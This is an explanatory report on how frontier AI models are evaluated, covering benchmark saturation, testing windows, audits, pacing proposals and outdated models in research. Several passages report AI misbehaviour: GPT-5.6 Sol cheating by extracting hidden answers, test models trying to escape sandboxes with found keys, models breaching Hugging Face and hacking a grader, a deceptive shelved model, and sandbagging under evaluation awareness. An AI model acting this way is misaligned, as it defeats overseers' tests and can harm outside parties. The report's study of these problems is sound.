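If METR built 50 new 32-hour tasks and measured human times instead of estimating them, two successful attempts at each task would take 50 × 2 × 32 = 3,200 hours of expert work. That would cost $160,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, or nearly $1 million for specialists who charge $300. Neither figure includes the cost of designing the tasks or of failed attempts. On the old suite, METR typically needed about four attempts per task, and it still lacked valid human times for 29% of the tasks, by Nguyen and Fithian's count.

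Those 50 tasks would already be too short, because a model with a horizon of 40 hours should pass more than half of them. They would have looked ambitious in the spring of 2026, when the longest task in the suite took about 30 hours. Using 160-hour tasks instead would take five times as many human hours. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months and the tasks have to grow with it, the hours needed to time people on a fixed number of tasks rise about tenfold each year.

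A company that trains frontier models could afford this for a while, but finding people would be harder. Lee doubts that METR could find many experienced programmers willing to spend weeks on a test, since some would have to quit their jobs to do it. More money also wouldn't make the longest tasks quicker to time. If a task takes one person four weeks, timing it takes at least four weeks, and the horizon may grow by a fifth in that period.

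### Ruling out dangerous abilities

A saturated test is a nuisance for a customer choosing between two models, but a more serious problem for safety decisions. Developers justify releasing a model partly by pointing to dangerous things it cannot do, such as carrying out AI research without people. Only failures on a test can support such a claim, because a pass shows that the model can do at least what was tested, not how much more it can do.

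The argument against fixed benchmarks is that models are saturating them faster, while harder tests take longer to build and cost more. At some point, a test is out of date before it is finished. If progress continues at its recent rate, by mid-2027 benchmarks from 2026 or earlier may be unable to rule out dangerous abilities in frontier models.

Anthropic had used a set of tests to show that earlier models could not fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Opus 4.6 reached the top of those tests, so to rule the ability out, Anthropic asked 16 of its own researchers, who said the model could not do the job.

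The argument seems right for tests that a program can mark, but it doesn't hold for all tests. In November 2026, METR's evaluation-design task and a set of real jobs from Epoch AI's office still produced clear failures. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on those jobs, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

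Real work is harder for models partly because it is messier. The tasks in METR's old suite were self-contained and had clear criteria for success. Models do far worse outside such tests. According to Faisal's summary, the writer and investor Ramez Naam used internal data from Google DeepMind and OpenAI to estimate the length of real tasks that models complete successfully 80% of the time. His estimates were about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart would give five hours and 11 hours. The comparison is rough because Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure and the tasks differ between companies. But OpenAI also says that its models do worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's original ones.

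A saturated test can understate a model's capabilities and still overstate how useful it is at work. The understatement matters more to someone worried about misuse, and the overstatement to a manager planning to replace staff.

But tests on real work have limits as a safety tool. An evaluator can't, for example, let a model attack a working hospital network to see whether it succeeds. Other methods try to get around this limit or avoid benchmarks altogether.

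**Unsolved problems** have no answer key to leak, and their difficulty isn't limited by what an examiner can solve. Evaluators can compare several models by giving them the same batch at the same time. But each problem works only once, because a published solution may end up in the next model's training data. Evaluators also learn little when a model fails at a problem that every human expert has failed to solve, so unsolved problems are better for revealing new abilities than for ruling them out.

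**Productivity studies** measure what people achieve with and without a model, which is closer to what a policymaker wants to know. But they are slow. One study of whether AI helps people develop biological weapons took months, while OpenAI and Anthropic each release a new model about once a month. In 2025, METR's study of software developers found no significant gain. METR later judged the method less reliable and began considering surveys and observational data.

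**Expert surveys** are quick enough to keep up with new models. Anthropic's staff knew Opus 4.6 better than almost anyone, but outsiders have good reason to be wary when a company's employees decide whether its product has crossed a safety threshold. Independent experts don't have that conflict of interest, but they tend to know less about unreleased models. Their forecasts can also go out of date quickly. By early March, Cotra, who works on these questions full-time, thought the January forecast was "much too conservative".

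**Outside audits** give an independent group access to a company's internal evidence. In October 2026, METR audited Anthropic to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and METR had the right to say that material had been redacted. METR could share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence was also open to several interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on the points that mattered most.

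An audit still looks like the best of these options for ruling out a dangerous ability, because auditors can combine test results with evidence of what a model is doing inside the company. But outsiders can't check the auditors' reasoning. Publishing the model's failures on hard, hand-marked tasks alongside the audit would give outsiders some evidence they could check.

### Cheating, and models that know they are being tested

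A model's score can be misleading even when it is far below the test's maximum. The simplest cause is cheating, when a model satisfies the scoring program without doing the task, for example by exploiting an error in the program. METR changed or removed some tasks in January because they were easy to cheat on. It also uses language models and keywords to search the records of each evaluation for suspicious attempts, and several people review those it flags. Undetected cheating matters more near the test's ceiling, where the result of one task can move a model's horizon by several hours.

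Training can inflate a score without any cheating. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks covered the range of lengths that mattered for the best models at the time, and that most of these were hacking exercises or machine learning tasks, which OpenAI has openly trained its coding models to do. Such training does make a model better at these tasks, but we can't assume that the model has improved as much at other work of the same length.

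*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognizes a test may behave differently than it would in ordinary use. It might follow rules more carefully, so that it looks safer than it is, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills. Making the tasks harder doesn't solve this, because an evaluator would still take a deliberate failure as evidence of safety.

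Evaluators can check whether a model is underperforming on purpose by reading what it writes while it works. METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning in 2025. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) says the review helped it conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and also revealed many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist about whether the results could be misleading gave METR further confidence.

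That method works only when a model's written reasoning reveals its cheating, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning does so less often than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The same review might therefore find less cheating in Astra than it found in GPT-5, even if Astra cheated just as often. An evaluator who finds fewer suspicious passages in a newer model's reasoning needs other evidence, such as a check of the finished work, before concluding that the model is more honest.

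More realistic tests should make it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested, but they are also riskier. Slater told Axios that models under test try to break out of the isolated computers that hold them, using whatever access keys they can find. The closer a test environment is to a working company network, the more damage such an attempt could do, so evaluators often have to keep the environment artificial in ways that a capable model might notice.

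## Testing a new model before release

Even a good test takes time to run. Companies test their own models before release, but they also set the release date and decide how many days and how much access outside evaluators get. METR, one such evaluator, has described in some detail how it uses that time.

### What takes one to two weeks

METR first has to get the model working. For an unreleased model, this means setting up controls on who can use it and debugging the unfamiliar behaviour of the developer's interface. If the model is open, meaning anyone can download it, METR has to find a hosting company that runs it correctly and keeps no copy of the data, because some of METR's tasks are secret.

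METR then learns how the model behaves on a small set of practice tasks. Much of this work is *elicitation*, which means finding the prompts, tools, settings and effort that bring out what a model can do. A language model can't open a file or run a program by itself, so METR has to choose a *scaffold*, the software that gives the model tools and passes the results back to it. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two of the options. If the model fails a practice task for a reason unrelated to its ability, such as a tool with confusing output formatting, METR adjusts the scaffold. METR keeps the practice tasks separate from the scored tasks so that it doesn't tune the setup to the scored ones.

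The main runs, about 1,000 in total, start only after this. They should take a day, but in practice the infrastructure breaks or a task needs repair, and METR has to restart some of them. The search for cheating and the human review follow. METR also checks that the model had enough tokens, since a model that ran out would fail tasks it could have finished. The whole process typically takes "at least 1-2 weeks of calendar time".

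The runs take about one day out of perhaps ten, and most of the rest goes on setting up, fixing and checking, so doubling the speed of the runs would save only half a day. An evaluator who has only three days will probably have to cut elicitation and review, and readers won't be able to tell from the final score. A rushed result can be wrong in either direction, because less elicitation tends to make a model look weaker than it is, while less review tends to leave cheating in the score, which makes the model look stronger.

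Publication can take much longer, because METR waits until it has an estimate it is confident in and the model is public. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, and METR had added it to its chart by 20 February. Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025, but METR didn't add it until 3 February 2026.

### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Good access to a model doesn't guarantee a usable result. METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, thirteen days before its general release. OpenAI had given METR the finished model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards), the model's unedited reasoning, a Codex setup guide, and answers to a questionnaire about risk.

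Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. On one task, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal what the secret tests checked. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
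|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The usual rule of counting cheating attempts as failures may understate Sol's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. Counting the attempts as successes credits Sol with work it didn't do. Leaving them out left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most, and the interval then extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

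METR still had to assess the risk, and it concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The inference was reasonable, but it was a weak outside check because OpenAI, the company under evaluation, supplied the scores, and because extrapolating a trend can't reveal the sudden jump that a pre-release test is supposed to catch. Another month of testing might not have helped much, because METR needed tasks that are harder to cheat on.

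METR found Sol's bad behaviour somewhat reassuring because much of it was easy to see. OpenAI's monitoring had caught incidents inside the company, and OpenAI had told METR about them, which suggested that it would also have noticed something worse. By the same reasoning, METR would worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. Ten weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it describes as better aligned than Sol but also harder to monitor. METR thinks traditional pre-release testing can't settle whether a model has improved or only become better at evading its monitors, and that doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

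### Days instead of weeks

Many testers work under worse conditions. In July 2026, some told Axios that they were getting far less time before release, sometimes days instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). They often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and its usage is capped. If the cap were 100 runs a day, METR's 1,000 runs would take ten days instead of one, and a team with five days would finish half.

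Some tests also cost more than an outside group can easily pay. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI estimated that running an evaluation could cost $1,000 to $10,000 per model (Pillay, 2024, *AI Models Are Getting Smarter. New Tests Are Racing to Catch Up*). Less than two years later, Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark. To build it responsibly, his team would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments for details of unpublished software flaws. At $50,000 to $100,000 each, twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million.

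Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, thinks the windows are short and access is limited because companies let outsiders in voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". For the Sol evaluation, for example, METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post before publication. The two informally understood that OpenAI was checking only for confidential material, and METR says it did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on private information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

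Complaints about time go back to at least April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups just days to assess its recent models. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com. GPT-4's testers had six months. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* says testers now sometimes had less than a week, and The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* says OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, defended the pace, saying the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are".

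All of these articles repeat one newspaper's reporting, so they amount to a single piece of evidence. The comparison with GPT-4 may also exaggerate the loss, since by 2025 testers had more ready-made tests and a better idea of what to look for. But TechBriefly (2025) reports that GPT-4's testers found concerning capabilities only after two months, which is hard to reconcile with Heidecke's reply. Testers in 2025 would have had to work eight or nine times as fast to find the same things in a week.

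Together, the reports are fairly good evidence that testing windows shrank between GPT-4 and o3. They are weaker evidence that windows have kept shrinking since, because testers were already talking about "days" in 2025. Returning to six-month windows would be difficult because OpenAI releases a model every 35 days, so its testers would be working on about five models at once.

### An annual report that couldn't wait a year

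Anyone who summarises the evidence for governments has a similar problem. The *International AI Safety Report*, which is backed by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, first appeared in January 2025. Its chair and lead writers published a "Key Update" later that year because they thought the field was moving too fast for a single annual report. Bengio and colleagues note that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from experts in over 100 fields, had risen from about 5% to about 25% since the start of the year. Reasoning models had gone from a recent development with uncertain implications to tools that millions of people used daily.

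During 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models with extra protections because of concerns about biological or similar weapons. The companies could not prove that the models were dangerous, but they couldn't rule it out either. Releasing with stronger safeguards is a sensible response to this uncertainty, provided that the safeguards work, so they need testing too. Pillay reports that when US and UK government institutes examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, the US testers got around its built-in safeguards in most cases.

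Bengio and colleagues note that evaluation awareness adds to the doubt about test results. Publishing faster gets the available evidence to policymakers sooner, but it doesn't resolve inconclusive tests.

### Thirty days for the US government

At the end of 2024, no binding rule required developers of leading models to allow outside testing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, told Pillay that such a rule was "basically a no-brainer", because a company benefits when its own tests find fewer problems.

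The United States has since chosen a voluntary approach, at least on paper. An executive order of June 2026 called for a framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it imposed no licensing requirement. The 30-day maximum would be enough time to run METR's evaluation about twice. However, the access goes to the government, so it doesn't directly help a nonprofit that shares a rate-limited connection with its peers.

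A 30-day wait also wouldn't make releases less frequent. Anthropic released a model about every 29 days in the first half of 2026. If it held each one back for 30 days, customers would get every model a month later but still about 29 days apart, and the government's testers would always have at least one new Claude model to examine.

The government also used much stronger powers in the first weeks of the voluntary scheme. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice. Companies that saw Anthropic lose its best models for nearly three weeks have a strong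 reason to volunteer their own for testing.

The quality of the government's testing is much harder to judge. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported in early November that officials would not disclose how the framework operates. Customers therefore can't treat a release under the framework as evidence that a model passed a particular test.

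### The release that OpenAI stopped

Testing has stopped at least one major release. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

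This is evidence that developers don't test only for show, since OpenAI gave up a new flagship while its rivals were releasing models every few weeks. The loss was limited, though, because GPT-6.1 Sol, from lower in the range, still came out at the end of September, and GPT-6.2 Astra was available by 18 November. OpenAI wrote that month in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

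An outside evaluation might not have had the same effect. METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol focused on capabilities rather than alignment, so a similar evaluation of GPT-6.1 Astra might have missed the problem. If outside evaluators had found it, they could have advised against the release, but OpenAI would still have made the decision.

### Testing during training

Some evaluators now think a test just before release comes too late. In a post quoted by Axios, Hobbhahn wrote that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", because a smart misaligned model would do damage during training or internal tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" scoring them.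 Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, but he adds that less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at his own company.

Hobbhahn's argument is convincing for misalignment and less so for misuse. A model with bad goals can cause harm as soon as its developer starts running it. Most criminals who want a model's help with a cyberattack have to wait for its release, so the release date still matters a great deal for misuse.

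Earlier testing requires a different kind of access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models during a fixed month, whether or not a release was near. Anthropic has since gone further, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that a METR team had begun to get "employee-like access". Amodei compares this to bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees, and wants such evaluators to examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished product.

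The difficulty is that evaluators who see more may be able to publish less of it. The table compares four METR assessments from 2026.

| Assessment | What METR could see | What happened at publication |
|---|---|---|
| Internal models at four companies | The most capable models and their unedited reasoning | No important redactions beyond those the report notes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The model before general release, its reasoning and some internal incidents | OpenAI had to approve the post; METR changed no conclusions |
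| Anthropic's August risk report | Only the company's own internal report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review; it redacted nothing |
| AI's effect on the speed of Anthropic's research | High access to internal evidence | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The third row comes from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who call their review "relatively lightweight". The fourth is METR's October audit, which covered an especially sensitive subject, so access may not be the only reason for the redactions.

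Because so much of the evidence is hidden, the evaluator's independence matters a great deal. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess. That addresses one conflict of interest, but not Chan's point about goodwill. A team that works inside a company has more to lose if the company ends the arrangement, and Anthropic's commitment is currently voluntary.

### Automated tests and fewer releases

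Automation would help if it sped up the slow steps. METR already uses language models to flag possible cheating, and a model could perhaps take over much of the debugging. Review is harder to automate, particularly when the model under test often cheats and the reviewing model is closely related to it. Test design is even harder to automate, as the November results from Kinniment and colleagues showed. Some ways of saving money are also dangerous. When Canal raised the price of software flaws with a frontier company, the company replied that its model could look for new ones on the open internet, which seems unwise after the Hugging Face breach.

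A developer could instead release models less often. If a team can test only half of a company's models, doubling the time between releases would let it test all of them. But each new model would then be a bigger advance over the last, and the strongest ones would stay longer inside the company, where Hobbhahn expects much of the harm. Announcing release dates well in advance might be an easier improvement. Evaluators could then have staff and computers ready when testing began, though they would have no more time to test.

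### Pacing the frontier

A company that alone gives testers more time risks losing customers to competitors that don't. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both do better by cooperating, but each has a reason not to. Developers might all prefer to slow down, but none wants to do so alone.

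*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had signed by the end of July, warns that if AI starts to automate AI research, capabilities may advance faster than people's ability "to understand or control the resulting systems". The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that would make a slowdown possible, since the world currently has no good way to agree on a pace or check that others are keeping to it. They don't ask for an immediate slowdown. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that companies should start designing these tools without waiting for the government. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording.

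Amodei turned the idea of pacing into a plan in his September essay. He defines pacing as companies taking enough time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators confirming that they have done so. Training would not stop. The release date would depend partly on testing, rather than testing having to fit in before a set date. The plan starts with embedded evaluators, then adds common standards and speed limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. The second step would need government support because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.

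Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Today's models can, and he believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed laws covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on AI that improves itself, and the overall pace of frontier AI development.

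An obvious objection to slowing AI development is that the proposal comes from the company in the lead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that unchecked competition is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning and preparing to sell shares to the public. He doubts that the industry should police itself. Amodei's argument gives this doubt some support, because he says that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That makes the plan easier for a leading company to accept, but it also gives everyone else a reason to be suspicious of it.

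In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports much of the proposed legislation and agrees with Amodei that a federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed. But he considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate" and argues that by staying at the frontier, the company pushes its rivals to move faster as well as to be more careful.

Whether pacing would favour the incumbents depends on the rule. If every company had to slow down in proportion, their ranking would stay roughly the same. If the limit applied only to models beyond the current frontier, companies further back could catch up while the leaders waited. A compulsory testing period would delay everyone's models equally, but the paperwork and staffing would burden a small developer more than Anthropic or OpenAI, unless the law exempted models well behind the frontier.

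## How old the models in published research are

Most people outside the AI companies learn what a model can do from published research, which tends to describe older models. Three audits from 2026 examined thousands of papers to measure how much older those models are. Their methods also help a reader judge how current a single study is.

### Days since release

Irene Gabashvili's *When Technology Outruns Science* measures the *model age at publication* of 1,845 papers from January 2023 to November 2026. This is the number of days from the release of the newest model in a paper to the paper's first appearance online.

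| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 to 28 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median age in days | 246 | 482 | 557 | 531 |
| Minimum age in the oldest tenth of papers | 365 | 654 | 996 | 1,295 |
| Share that appeared after a successor's release | 69% | 90% | 92% | 97% |

The rise after 2023 is partly because ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022, so a paper from 2023 could hardly cover a chatbot more than 13 months old. Gabashvili also found most of the early papers through existing systematic reviews and most of the later ones through new searches, which may have contributed to the rise. The levelling-off since 2025 is more certain, because papers from the new searches alone have almost the same medians (537 days in 2025 and 523 in 2026).

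Even if the models in published research stay about the same age, research can fall further behind as launches become more frequent. At the average rates Segreto counted, OpenAI would have made about seven launches in the 557 days before mid-July 2025 and about twelve in the 531 days before mid-July 2026.

The gap is also growing for the papers whose models are oldest at publication. In the oldest tenth, a paper published in July 2026 included no model released after December 2022, when ChatGPT was about a month old.

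Kim, Landman and Sundaram, whose figures Gabashvili cites, found that the median age of the models in 5,343 medical papers was 14.2 months, and newer releases were available for 94% of them. The health papers in Gabashvili's own collection have the same median. Since the two teams chose their papers differently, a median of about 14 months for medicine seems fairly reliable.

### Points behind the frontier

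Gringras and Salahshoor measured capability with the ECI, Epoch AI's single scale, rather than counting days, which treats a flagship and a budget model from the same week as equally current. They started with 112,303 results from OpenAlex, a database of scholarly works, and had an AI model read titles and abstracts to find papers that evaluated a named language model. This left 18,574 papers, most from 2023 to early 2026, in medicine, law, coding, education, scientific reasoning and other fields. For 12,668 of these, they could compare the best model in the paper with the best one publicly available at the time of the test.

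The median gap was 10.45 points. The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year over the period, so the typical paper was about ten months of progress behind at the time of the test.

But the researchers usually had to guess when the test took place. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text they could analyse gave a date. For the rest, they assumed the test took place 180 days before publication, and the result depends heavily on that number.

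| Assumed time from test to publication | Median gap in ECI points |
|---|---|
| None | 14.84 |
| 90 days | 12.63 |
| 180 days | 10.45 |
| 270 days | 7.74 |
| 365 days | 3.83 |

An earlier test date gives a smaller gap because the frontier was lower then. The top row is the most useful because it needs almost no guess about the test date. It shows roughly how far the model in a paper is behind the best model available when the paper comes out. At 12.5 points a year, that is about 14 months of progress, close to the ages in the other two counts.

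Among the 746 papers that stated a test date and had a scored model, the median gap was only 3.52 points, or three to four months of progress. This may be because researchers who report dates also choose newer models, or because the typical paper takes much longer than 180 days to come out. Assuming a full year instead gives almost the same gap for the whole collection, which fits the second explanation. The first explanation would mean that most researchers start well behind the frontier, while the second would mean that they start close to it and fall behind while they analyse, write and wait for publication.

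The researchers also assumed that "ChatGPT" meant GPT-3.5 in the 1,897 papers that gave no version. The full text of 189 of these papers named the model, and in 119 it was more capable than GPT-3.5. Assuming instead that everyone used the best model ChatGPT offered at the time cuts the overall median to 2.21 points. That assumption is too generous, because even after GPT-4o came out, 46 of 75 papers that named their model in the full text had used an older one. Excluding every paper that mentions ChatGPT without a version gives a median of 7.49 points.

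According to Gringras and Salahshoor, the gap is growing by 4.07 points a year, but not steadily. The median gap was 12.63 in 2023, 2.21 in 2024 and 14.01 from 2025 on. The 2023 figure is the distance between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models that dominated research that year. GPT-4 then became the most common choice while it was still near the frontier, so the gap shrank. It remained the most common choice until the autumn of 2025, a year after the first reasoning models began to raise the frontier.

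Readers often can't see the gap from the abstract. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" or language models in general. Someone who reads that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis" may not realise that the researchers tested one cheap model with its reasoning turned off. The full text doesn't always help, since only 21.2% of papers on reasoning-capable models disclosed whether reasoning was on.

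In medicine, law, education and scientific reasoning, 8.9% of papers had a gap of at least 12 points, used minimal settings or left important ones out, and drew a general conclusion about AI without comparing the model with people.

### What would have happened if researchers had never switched

Bin Tareaf and colleagues analysed 11,628 records on language models in medicine from PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. In about half of them, the title or abstract named a model that the team could date. The mean age of these models rose from about four months in early 2023 to about 18 months in spring 2026.

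The age of the models studied was bound to rise somewhat unless researchers switched models. If a developer stops updating a family of models, the models in studies of that family get three months older every quarter. To measure how much newer choices had offset this, the team calculated how model age would have changed if each family had kept its 2023 share of the literature and only the ages within each family had changed.

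With these choices frozen, the mean age would have grown by 0.753 quarters per quarter. The figure is below 1 because developers kept updating some of the families that researchers were already using in 2023. The actual growth was 0.329 quarters per quarter, so the proportion that newer choices offset is

1 − 0.329 / 0.753 = 0.56

or 56%, with a 95% interval from 50% to 65%. An offset of 100% would have kept the mean age constant. With frozen choices, it would have reached 10.92 quarters by the spring of 2026, or almost 33 months instead of 18.

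The ages are probably too low, because the team dated each model family by the newest version available when the study came out. If every study had used the earliest version of each family it named, the mean age would have grown by 0.673 quarters per quarter, about twice the reported rate.

In science more broadly, researchers seem to be moving on from models sooner. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, tracked 62 models through 108,514 papers that cite them, and separated papers that used a model to produce results from those that only mentioned it. Use of the 2019 models peaked about four years after release, while use of the 2023 models peaked after a year and a half. With each later release year, the time to peak fell by 27%, and the time use stayed above half its peak fell by 23%.

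These rates may exaggerate the change. The data end in 2025, so a 2023 model could not show a peak at four years, and Trišović excluded models whose use was still rising. However, the trend held in checks that excluded the youngest models. If the trend is real, the same publication delay now takes up a larger share of the time that other researchers use a model.

### Why the delay is so long

Most of the delay comes before peer review. For 545 journal articles, Gabashvili could separate the time before and after the journal received the manuscript. The median time from the model's release to receipt was 299 days, and the median from receipt to publication was 137 days.

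Of the 494 articles published after the release of a successor to the model they studied, 80.6% were submitted when the successor was already out. Among articles on models with a known successor, instant peer review would have reduced the share published after the successor's release from 92% to 74%.

The dates can't show whether, during those 299 days, researchers adopted the model late, waited for ethical approval, spent months on the tests, or submitted the paper to other journals first. Gabashvili found no clear difference at this stage between studies that used human marking and those that used computer marking, although human marking seems a likely cause of delay. Complicated evaluations didn't use significantly older models than simple ones either. Both results are tentative, since Gabashvili could establish who did the marking in only 40% of cases.

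Cost and access are also plausible causes. In about a third of the papers that Gringras and Salahshoor could score, the developer already offered a stronger model from the same family at the time of testing, released within 90 days of the tested one. Most of these papers tested GPT-3.5 when GPT-4 was available. Publication delays can't explain this gap, because it existed before the papers were written up. Neither audit measured how much cost contributed to it.

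Randomised trials, medicine's strongest form of evidence, tend to test particularly old models. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that the median trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for preprints (papers that researchers post before peer review). They attribute this mainly to the choice of model. Of the 58 trials whose model they could date, 62% tested a family with no new release since the end of 2023, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families that developers were still updating, trials tested models of almost the same age as other studies did. The team concludes that researchers could fix much of the problem by choosing different models.

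This conclusion is too strong. The last comparison includes only 22 trials, and its method hides the delays it is supposed to rule out. A two-year trial that began in 2023 with GPT-3.5, then a current model, would count as a trial of a discontinued family, even though the only problem was the time it took. A slow trial of GPT-4 would look current because the method assigns it the newest GPT-4 version available at publication, regardless of which version the patients' doctors used.

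The 62% may also be too high because the team groups "ChatGPT" with GPT-3.5. Gringras and Salahshoor checked full texts and found that this is often wrong. It would be better to compare each trial's model with those available when the trial was registered.

### Does an old model make a finding wrong?

Vinay Prasad, a physician who writes a blog, called a medical AI paper from June 2026 "already obsolete" because its latest tests dated from February. By that standard almost no journal article could be current, since journals take roughly four months to publish a paper after receiving it. Prasad also assumes that a newer model would have changed the result.

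The audits don't support that assumption, and their authors don't make it. Gringras and Salahshoor write that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". They checked whether papers with negative conclusions had tested models further behind the frontier, as one might expect if old models made AI look worse than it is, and found no overall link. In journals, the models in negative papers were 0.90 points further behind than those in positive papers, but in preprints they were 1.72 points closer to the frontier. Both differences are small compared with the median gap.

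Someone has to repeat a study to learn whether its finding still holds. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) describes a test from 2025 in which a language model wrote autobiographical scenes about real days in a person's life, and checkers compared them with the documented record. A year later, two newer models received the same instructions for 60 of those days, and both failed the check on every day, as the old model had. A better model may not help when the task itself causes the failure. Here, the instructions contained little information about each day apart from a quotation, so even an excellent model would probably have had to invent most of the scene.

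Other findings hold only in part for newer models. *Judge AI* (2026) repeated an experiment on legal decisions after readers complained that the original model was out of date. Some readers wanted the study to wait for a "final" language model. The main result held, as the newer models still decided cases more like law students than professional judges. But half of the models that could read the full case files were influenced by how sympathetic the defendant was, while the original model was not. The original model had worked from summaries, so the fuller files may explain some of the change.

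The model's role in the study also matters. *CARE-MH* (2026) repeated earlier mental-health evaluations and replaced models that were no longer available. Most scores changed by less than 0.05, even in some cases where a newer model graded the answers. Replacing the model that answered the questions caused much larger changes.

Researchers also use models as tools for studying something else. *The Hidden Methodological Layer* (2026), a review of software engineering research, gives the example of a model that only labels data, and whose labels the researchers check against a reliable reference. Using a different model might then have little effect on the findings.

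Whether a finding is out of date therefore depends on what it claims as well as on the paper it appears in. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) contrasts a ranking of models, which one new release can overturn, with a finding about whether students trust AI, which may stay useful for much longer. Similarly, the claim that a particular model scored 68% in May 2025 remains true if the test was sound, while the claim that language models in general score 68% may be false by the time the paper appears.

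*One Run Is Not Enough* came out in November 2026 but reports tests run between March and June 2025, so its results were at least 17 months old when it was published. The researchers tested four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini, on 41 data-science questions and found that the models' answers varied from one run to the next.

This finding doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra is equally unstable, and the researchers say they don't claim that. A reader who knew only the publication date might have assumed it applied to current models. The researchers' advice to run a test more than once is still sound, because it requires only that answers might vary, and a reader who rejected the paper for its age would have missed it.

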